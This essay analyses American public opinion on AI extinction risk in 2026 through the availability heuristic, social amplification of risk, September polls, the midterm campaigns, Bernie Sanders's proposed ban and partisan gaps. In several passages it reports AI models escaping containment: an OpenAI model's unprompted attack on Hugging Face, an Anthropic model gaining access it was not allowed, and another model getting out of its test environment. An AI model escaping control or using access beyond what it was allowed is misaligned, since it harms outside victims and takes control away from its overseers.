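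In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples. In one experiment, they asked people whether certain letters, such as K, appear more often at the start of an English word or in third place. Most people chose the start, because it is easier to think of "kitchen" than "acknowledge", although K is about twice as common in third place. In a later study, Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma did. Asthma killed roughly twenty times as many, but tornadoes make the news much more often.

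Before July 2026, most people asked for an example of an AI that had escaped its makers could think only of films. Participants in the second round of focus groups named *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *The Terminator* and several others, though the script had prompted them by mentioning Hollywood. Films provide vivid examples, but people know to discount them because they are fiction. A real case removes that reason, and people can then draw on the films to imagine the danger. This may be why the resemblance to fiction made warnings easy to laugh at in 2023 but seemed to help in the focus groups.

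It also helps explain why the executives' names did badly, as the appeal to expert opinion had in the AI Impacts experiment. A list of worried people gives listeners nothing to picture, and until this incident a campaigner warning of loss of control had few real victims to describe. The incident apparently gave listeners something to picture, even though the victim was a company.

A person who worried more after hearing about the Hugging Face incident may have learned something from it, even though the availability heuristic often misleads people. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that AI companies can't reliably contain their best models. She thinks the probability of a public escape by mid-2026 is 40% if they can't and 5% if they can. Once she hears of an escape, her probability that they can't contain their models rises to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.025), or about 89%. If she also thinks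 that poor containment has a 10% chance of leading to extinction, and that good containment would prevent it, her estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 5% to about 9%.

The incident is strong evidence for one step of the argument but only modest evidence for its conclusion. It doesn't show whether a model that can break into a company could defeat humanity, or would want to. Someone whose estimate of the risk jumped from 5% to 60% probably treated one memorable story as evidence for the whole argument.

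An OpenAI employee told Booth that the event felt like "a big warning shot" from outside, but that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. If that is true, OpenAI's staff had less to learn from the event than the public did, and should have changed their minds much less.

The two explanations also lead to different predictions, because memories weaken with age and evidence doesn't. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that the number of Americans who buy flood insurance jumps in the year after a flood, then gradually returns to its earlier level. The river is as dangerous as before, so the buyers seem to be forgetting. If concern about AI falls in the same way during a year without new incidents, availability will have been a large part of the cause.

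### How a small accident becomes a large signal

Availability is a process in one person's mind, but most people learn of distant events from others. In 1988 Roger Kasperson, Paul Slovic and several colleagues proposed a theory of how this affects people's reactions, which they called the social amplification of risk. News of a danger passes through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends, who choose what to repeat, what to leave out and what to compare it with, so the danger can seem larger or smaller. The public's response then has effects of its own, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new laws.

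In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine. Four people died and about 250 were contaminated. More than 100,000 people queued to be checked for radiation, and hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away guests from the city. Public concern can also be small compared with the harm. Radon, a natural radioactive gas, causes an estimated 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, but it seeps into houses without any event for journalists to report.

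Slovic argued that people respond to an accident partly for what it signals about the future. A train crash may kill many people without doing much to change opinions of trains, because people already know how trains go wrong. But a minor accident with an unfamiliar technology can alarm a whole country if people take it as a sign of what is coming. The Hugging Face incident fits this description, since people who called it a warning shot were talking about what a more capable model might do.

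Two similar cases show how much the response to an incident depends on how news of it spreads. In April, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access it wasn't supposed to have. A researcher found out when the model emailed him while he was eating lunch in a park. On July 20, the day before its announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another model that had got out of its test environment. Observers still treated Hugging Face as the first real case. It involved an outside victim that had gone to the police and published a report, and OpenAI's updates gave journalists something new to write about.

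President Trump continued to dismiss warnings about existential risk. The two states' reporting laws could also let a similar event go unreported in future, because a company may decide not to disclose an escape that falls below the threshold. The public's sense of the danger therefore depends partly on what companies choose to disclose.

The theory has two weaknesses. First, the word "amplification" suggests a correct level of concern that society then distorts, but experts disagree so widely about AI that nobody can say what that level is. Second, the theory is better at describing a reaction afterwards than at predicting one. If Americans had ignored the incident, one could have used it to explain that just as easily, by citing OpenAI's technical language and how little damage the attack did.

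### The polls of September

Within ten weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, several pollsters asked Americans about AI. The table gives the wording as closely as the published accounts allow.

| Poll | What people were answering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 13–15 | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released September 30 | How concerned they are that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |
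| Quinnipiac, same poll | Whether they worry more about AI "being used by humans to do harm to humanity" or "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity" | 52% use by humans, 33% autonomous agents |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% none at all |

The London firm Public First ran the Politico poll online with 2,064 adults, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Its top three answers add up to 63% who saw such a risk, but journalists exaggerated this result. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described it as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described it as terror. A homeowner can think there is a moderate risk of flooding without being terrified of it. Still, 37%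 called the risk from AI significant or almost certain, which is remarkable.

Quinnipiac's 73% measures concern that people expressed when asked, and the words "could potentially" in the question made it easy to agree. Quinnipiac's comparison of misuse and autonomous agents is more informative because people had to choose, and a majority worried more about other people using AI to do harm. The poll came just after a summer in which AI agents attacked a company without anyone telling them to, so this is some evidence that the incident didn't dominate the public's idea of the danger. People who chose misuse may still have feared autonomous agents too. The incident is also worrying on both counts, because a criminal could deliberately give similar models the same kind of task.

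CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and they were hopeful about scientific advances. CBS News also found concern about jobs, so fear of losing control of AI had not replaced fear of unemployment.

### Believing people one doesn't trust

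Seventy-four percent of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This makes executives poor messengers, as Engagious found with conservatives. The distrust predated the incident. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they were trying to replace human workers.

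Yet about half of the respondents in Politico's poll said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe their own warnings. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing, the explanation that critics of the 2023 statement had favoured. People can distrust AI companies and still believe these warnings, just as they can distrust a drug company's advertisements and still believe the company when it recalls a drug, because a recall loses it money. Distrust may even increase support for rules, since people who don't trust the companies have little reason to let them check their own work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development.

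Listeners could believe the accounts of the incident without trusting an executive's forecast or liking either company, because the culprit, OpenAI, and the victim, Hugging Face, agreed about the main facts. OpenAI's admission was embarrassing, and Hugging Face had detected the attack before it knew who was responsible. A determined sceptic could still see OpenAI's description of the attack as advertising, since it mentioned its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities".

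This suggests a campaigner speaking to conservatives should describe what happened and who confirmed it, rather than list famous people who are afraid. She should also keep to the published facts. If she says an AI tried to take over a company, and her listeners later learn that it was cheating on a test, she will have wasted one of the few examples that convinced people on both sides.

### Did the incident change national opinion?

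The available comparisons with polls from before July don't show a large jump in worry, so the incident may not have caused the worry that pollsters measured in September. Checking this requires answers to the same question from before July.

Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question about human survival, but it had asked before whether AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. In September 53% expected more harm, compared with 55% in March. The larger change came before March, when the figure rose 11 points from the previous April (Bloomberg, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026). Over the same period, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). In the March poll, 80% of people were very or somewhat concerned about AI (Texas Scorecard, 2026).

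The incident may have affected public opinion more than the flat result suggests. An attack on a company that most Americans have never heard of gives them no reason to expect more harm in their own daily lives. It could have made them more afraid for humanity without changing their answer about their own lives.

Other pollsters had also found widespread worry before July. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 71% in May, compared with the 64% that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October from a differently worded poll. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in late June, against 50% a year before. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), by researchers at Rutgers University, did find that the share of Americans who are angry about AI had grown,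 from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. That matters for campaigners, because anger was the emotion that predicted action in Social Change Lab's trial, but a rise measured over almost two years can't be attributed to an event in the last few weeks of that period.

YouGov has the longest series of polls on extinction itself, repeatedly asking Americans how worried they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, the month after the laughter at the White House, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. By late 2024 this had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. Concern therefore fell before it rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public slowly overcame its denial. Some time before the incident, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though that wording covers more than AI.

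High figures are not new either. Reason cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten the future of civilization. That is a lower bar than the threat to human survival in Quinnipiac's question, but it shows that a pollster could get a majority in 2023 with suitable wording. Much of the apparent difference between 2023 and 2026 may come from comparing a room of reporters with a national sample.

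Concern about AI probably rose somewhat in September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since polling on the question began in March. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, and the margin for the difference between them is about four, so this rise could be chance. It also came several weeks after the incident.

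Other events affected the September polls. In the days before the Politico poll, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and Amodei published an essay asking the leading companies to slow down together, which Musk and Altman endorsed. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade at more than 10%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. In mid-August, most of the people in Engagious's focus groups had not heard of the Hugging Face incident. The September warnings seem to have reached far more people than news of the attack did, although people exaggerate how closely they follow the news and focus groups are not a national sample.

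Low awareness limits how much the incident could have directly raised public concern. Suppose 30% of Americans had heard of it by September and it made a fifth of them newly concerned about human survival. National concern would have risen by 0.3 × 0.2, or six percentage points. That would be a large effect for one event, but too small to make a largely unworried public frightened.

The incident's indirect effect could have been larger. If the attack helped persuade Coxon to resign or Amodei to write his essay, then an event that looks like a rival cause was partly a result of the incident, as the theory of social amplification would predict. Interviews with the two men, unlike polls, could help settle this.

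Another result is awkward for Engagious's conclusion. If hearing about the attack persuades conservatives in particular, their concern should have grown as the story spread, but YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that concern had risen only among liberals since 2023. Perhaps few conservatives had heard the story, or perhaps hearing it persuades them only when someone tells it carefully and they have agreed to listen for an hour. A pollster could test these explanations by asking a national sample whether they know of the incident, describing it to a random half of those who don't, and then asking everyone YouGov's question.

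## Jobs and loss of control in the 2026 American elections

The United States held midterm elections on November 3, 2026, five weeks after a Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. Candidates had spent months deciding which worries about AI to spend advertising money on. Their choices are a different kind of evidence from surveys and focus groups, because a campaign that picks the wrong message wastes money and may lose the seat.

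### What the campaigns warned about

WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, lists three worries that candidates of both parties campaigned on, and loss of control isn't one of them. The three are job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and the safety of children who spend more and more time with chatbots.

Data centres were an especially common target. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, which works to elect Democrats to the House, is not allowed to plan advertisements with outside groups, so it posts suggested messages on public web pages where those groups can find them. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that these messages mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key battleground races. A typical attack was that a Republican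 had "backed a bill to give data center developers $80b in tax breaks", which voters could dislike without having any opinion about AI. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races running advertisements against technology companies or data centres.

Republicans used the issue too. A super PAC backed by President Trump attacked Democrats for their links to data centres. (Super PACs can spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.) James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

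At least one advertisement raised the risk of extinction. It ran in Montana, some time before Paul Christiano's lectures in Toronto, and showed him warning that AI might wipe out humanity. The state was unusually receptive, since Mauk, Saldin and Larson (2026), in the Montana Public Radio programme *AI enters the chat*, had already described the dangers of unregulated AI as a focal point of the campaign in September. Extinction had come last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test a year earlier, so it is notable that any campaign paid to broadcast it. Hashim and colleagues mention no other such advertisement, and nobody seems to have measured whether this one won votes.

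Groups that care mainly about AI also spent heavily. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $44.4 million from super PACs that want stricter rules and $27.9 million from those allied with the industry. The largest industry group, Leading the Future, had raised more than $140 million (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the industry's groups were changing tactics because voters of both parties disliked AI so much.

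Voters who distrust AI companies could have found company money on both sides of the debate over AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew $25 million from Leading the Future after tech workers objected. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which raises money for candidates who favour AI safety rules. Anyone who thinks warnings about AI are marketing will find Anthropic's donation suspicious, though an AI company takes a risk when it helps elect people who would regulate it.

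### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls gave wildly different answers about whether AI affected people's votes.

| Poll | What voters were asked | Share who chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena, national | The most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% (AI or data centres) |
| New York Times/Siena, battleground states | The same | Under 1% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% |
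| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were in their vote | 56% said crucial or major |

Hashim and colleagues report the first three results and Gage the last. They show the familiar difference between salience and the concern people express when asked about an issue. The exit poll named AI and combined it with data centres, and respondents could call any number of other issues a major factor as well. A Michigan voter who chose a candidate because of grocery prices could truthfully say that data centres had mattered too, because of her electricity bill.

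A small share of voters can still matter. Hashim and colleagues point out that AI ranked above crime and gun policy in the battleground poll, although it had influenced almost nobody's vote at the previous election. Brad Carson, who leads the Public First network, argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", as campaigners on guns and abortion have done for decades.

The Democrats won easily, with at least 256 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate by WilmerHale's count. The next morning, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But Chow (2026) wrote in TIME's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres had helped shape key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the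 Democrats' victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

Hashim's view is better supported. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, which Public First called "a crushing blow" to the industry. But Republicans lost almost everywhere that year. Gage notes that all 11 candidates targeted by two groups critical of the industry lost. If each had a 90% chance of losing anyway, there was about a 31% chance that all 11 would lose, and such groups tend to choose opponents who look beatable. The most interesting case is Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who was opposed by one of the groups, Guardrails Alliance, and lost to a democratic socialist. A wave of support for Democrats can't explain his defeat, but the two candidates differed on much besides AI.

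The ballot measures are much clearer evidence, because people were voting only on data centres. Forty of the 41 local measures went against the industry. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs told investors to expect temporary bans that could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

These votes give some reason to doubt that campaigns about everyday harms will win only everyday remedies. People who wanted lower electricity bills may have slowed the training of more powerful AI, which campaigners against extinction have asked for directly and failed to achieve. But the limit is weak, because a company that can't build in Ohio can build in another state or country, and a town that gets cheap power and a generous tax payment may change its mind.

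### How Bernie Sanders joins the two warnings

Most candidates who talked about AI focused on one or two harms. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, tries to combine nearly all of them in a single argument, in which job loss and extinction have the same cause.

He began with jobs. In October 2025, his staff on the Senate's labour committee published a report called *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, which estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. The estimate deserves little weight, since the staff got it partly by asking ChatGPT which tasks AI could do. The report proposed a 32-hour week without loss of pay, a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, and seats for workers on company boards. These are all employment policies that assume the technology will arrive.

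Two months later he widened the argument in an essay for the Guardian. He started with the enormous wealth of the people building AI and what they might do to workers, then covered democracy, privacy, loneliness and war. Towards the end he raised the fear that people could lose control of the planet to machines smarter than them. The same month he called for a moratorium on new data centres, to "give democracy a chance to catch up".

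By September 2026, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had introduced a bill on the last item on that list, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Newsweek reported in December that Sanders had called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech after the elections and again asked for a pause and a ban.

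Both halves of Sanders's argument are about control. He tells workers that a few billionaires are making decisions about their lives without asking them, which many already believe. He then says that these same people may not be able to control what they are building. A listener who has accepted the first claim need only believe that the billionaires are reckless as well as greedy to accept the second. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends an approach similar to the first half of this argument. It wants campaigners to treat AI as a fight over power, name the industry as an opponent of working people, and focus on issues close to people's daily lives.

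The connection between these concerns is weaker than it sounds, however, because having the wrong people control AI is a different problem from having nobody control it. Suppose Congress took the leading AI company away from its owners and gave it to an elected board of nurses and truck drivers, who shared the profits fairly. That would address Sanders's complaint about oligarchs. But if the company's next model had learned to resist correction, the board would be in as much danger as the billionaire owners had been.

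The remedies also conflict, because a shorter working week at full pay depends on AI making the economy more productive, and a pause would delay those gains. The warnings about jobs and loss of control are most compatible when the remedy is to stop or slow development. Sanders had already asked for a moratorium on data centres for the sake of workers and democracy, so he would plausibly want something like his ban even if the risk of extinction were zero. A worker who supports him because she is worried about her job is therefore getting roughly what she was promised.

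### What his critics say

The libertarian magazine Reason replied in November that the ban would criminalize AI that people already use. Its objection is to the part of the bill about precursors. A law that banned only superintelligence would take effect too late, since by then there might be nobody able to enforce it. The drafters therefore have to ban something that comes earlier, which is likely to have other uses. Enriched uranium poses the same problem for nuclear law because it can also fuel power stations, but inspectors can measure how enriched it is, while there is no agreed way to measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence.

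So this is a serious criticism of the drafting, but a much weaker one of the aim. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, which suggests he has taken some notice of the problem. The narrower ban would be easier to define, but still difficult, because AI already writes much of the leading companies' code.

President Trump objects that China will gain an advantage if America slows down. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah interviewed for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), was unimpressed by the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it". But a national ban leaves other countries free to continue, and neither American workers nor humanity as a whole is much safer if the dangerous system is built in China instead. Sanders needs to answer this objection on both jobs and loss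 of control.

### Whether worry about jobs leads to the larger risk

Sanders is betting that he can persuade people who fear for their jobs to worry about losing control of AI too. But they might worry only about jobs, as Blumenthal seemed to do in May 2023, and treat that smaller problem as the whole risk.

In the September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many to protecting workers. At least about 60% of respondents must have given both answers, so for most people, concern about work hasn't replaced concern about control.

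Respondents weren't simply calling everything important, since only about half gave high priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

One interviewee, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota named Ron Theusch, had both fears. He said his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, and he could picture a line of driverless trucks running day and night along the motorway near his home. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which, he said, "the robots came back and killed everybody". He then said he could do nothing to control where AI was going. Theusch got from jobs to extinction by himself, but he lacks a reason to think he could affect either. Research on fear appeals suggests that a campaigner should work on giving him one.

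The poll can't show whether one worry causes the other. Researchers could test this by surveying the same people twice, a year apart, and looking at those who weren't worried about loss of control the first time. If 20% of those who feared for their jobs had become worried about control by the second survey, compared with 10% of the rest, worry about jobs would seem to lead people to worry about the larger risk. If the figures were reversed, worry about jobs would seem to take the place of worry about control. But naturally anxious people might come to have both worries even if neither caused the other, so an experiment would be better. A campaign could show one random group an advertisement about jobs and another an advertisement about something unrelated, then compare how many in each group sign a petition for safety tests on advanced AI.

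During the campaign, candidates mostly talked about jobs and electricity bills instead of loss of control. But Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 with tough safety standards and compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models, and WilmerHale expects lawmakers to question companies about how they test models before release. If they are right, voters who were thinking mainly about the economy will have elected people who act on loss of control. Blumenthal, too, had talked about jobs and then proposed much broader measures.

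### The gap between liberals and conservatives

In 2023 Americans on the left and right were about equally afraid that AI would end humanity. Since then they have moved apart.

| Question | Liberals or Democrats | Conservatives or Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | 42% | 45% |
| The same, September 2026 | 61% | 44% |
| AI's risks are "very serious", September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
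| AI is developing too fast, September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

The first two rows compare liberals with conservatives and come from YouGov. The other rows compare Democrats with Republicans and come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the Associated Press poll reported in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

Liberals used to be three points less likely than conservatives to fear that AI could end humanity, and are now 17 points more likely. The change came entirely from liberals growing more worried. Conservatives are about as concerned as they were when reporters laughed at Peter Doocy's question, and more than four in ten of them have this fear.

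People disagree more about how dangerous AI is than about whether somebody should keep it under control. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to human control of AI and to protecting workers. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% of adults chose the Democrats, 21% chose the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither.

### Judging risks by the company one keeps

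One explanation for the new gap is cultural cognition, the theory that people judge a danger partly by what it would mean for the values of their group. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky proposed an early version in 1982. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues later made the theory measurable by placing people on two scales, from egalitarian to hierarchical and from communitarian to individualist. In their studies, people who favour both hierarchy and individual freedom tend to doubt dangers that would justify restrictions on business. Egalitarian communitarians, who already suspect business of causing harm, believe in such dangers more readily.

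A shop owner in a conservative town has no effect on the climate by worrying about it, but he can lose friends and customers if he says the wrong thing. It therefore makes sense for him to believe what the people around him believe, even if the country would be better off with everybody following the evidence.

In an experiment published in 2009, Kahan's group found a pattern similar to the history of AI in opinions about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. Most of the roughly 1,800 American participants knew little about it. Those who got no information had similar opinions whatever their values, but those who read a short, balanced account of the risks and benefits split according to their values. In a later study on climate change, the people who were best at science and arithmetic were the most divided. If AI works the same way, explaining the risk to more people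 could widen the gap between people with different values.

YouGov's trend partly fits the theory. There was hardly any gap in 2023, when AI was new to most people, and a large one three years later. But under the theory, conservatives should also have become less worried as they learned that the remedy was regulation, and they didn't. The theory also doesn't explain why the Republicans in Roniger's experiment saw higher risks than other Americans.

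A simpler explanation is that people follow their parties. Two writers quoted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) observed that Republicans were following the Trump administration in doubting any regulation of AI, while Democrats emphasized consumer protection and the danger of concentrated corporate power. Liberals may also be more frightened because they don't trust Trump. In the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was dealing with AI. If distrust of the president explains the gap, liberals should become somewhat less worried under a Democratic president and conservatives should start to worry, whereas a gap that comes from deeper values should persist.

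### Republicans who are alarmed

Several prominent Republicans don't behave as either explanation would suggest. In September 2025, Josh Hawley of Missouri and Blumenthal proposed federal testing of the most advanced AI systems, including for the danger of losing control of them. Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes how, in July 2025, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee abandoned a deal with her fellow Republican Ted Cruz, which ended an attempt to stop states from regulating AI. She was not arguing about extinction, so her case shows only that a conservative can want AI regulated.

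Defenders of cultural cognition can reply that conservatism includes both people who want government to leave business alone and people who want to protect family, faith and community from forces that might break them up. A machine that raises children, replaces fathers at work and is under nobody's control threatens much of what the second group values. Hawley and Bannon belong more to that group, so their alarm could come from their values too.

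This is plausible, but a theory that uses values to explain both one conservative's calm and another's alarm hasn't yet faced a test it could fail. A pollster could test it by asking people about hierarchy and individualism as well as whether they call themselves conservative. The theory predicts that among conservatives with equal knowledge of AI, individualists will be much less worried than communitarians. If there is no difference, party loyalty or something else must explain how worried conservatives are.

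### What polarisation would cost

A message that makes liberals furious and conservatives suspicious could win an election but leave campaigners without the Republican votes they need to pass a law. With 55 seats in the Senate, Democrats need five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate on most bills. To override a presidential veto, they would need 12 Republican senators and, with 256 seats in the House, 34 Republican representatives.

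Sanders's way of joining the two warnings carries this risk. His supporters like the word "oligarchs," but many conservatives take it as a sign that the speaker is on the other side before he has mentioned AI. He needn't drop the word, since he means it and someone has to persuade the left. But a movement with him as its main spokesman would probably find it harder to win Republican votes. The statement on superintelligence avoided this problem because its signatories were politically mixed, so most readers could find someone they already trusted.

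Messengers can also change the values they appeal to. In 2013 two psychologists found that conservatives supported environmental protection more after reading about contamination and purity than after reading about harm and care. A similar message about AI might appeal to parents' authority over what their children hear, or to a government's duty to keep control of its own weapons.

Tailoring the message too closely to each party could divide supporters. If liberals hear that AI is a plot by billionaires and conservatives hear that it is an attack on the family, the two groups may want different laws, and each may be embarrassed to discover who its allies are. People in both parties already want to keep AI under human control, and a campaigner can make that case to either party in the same words.
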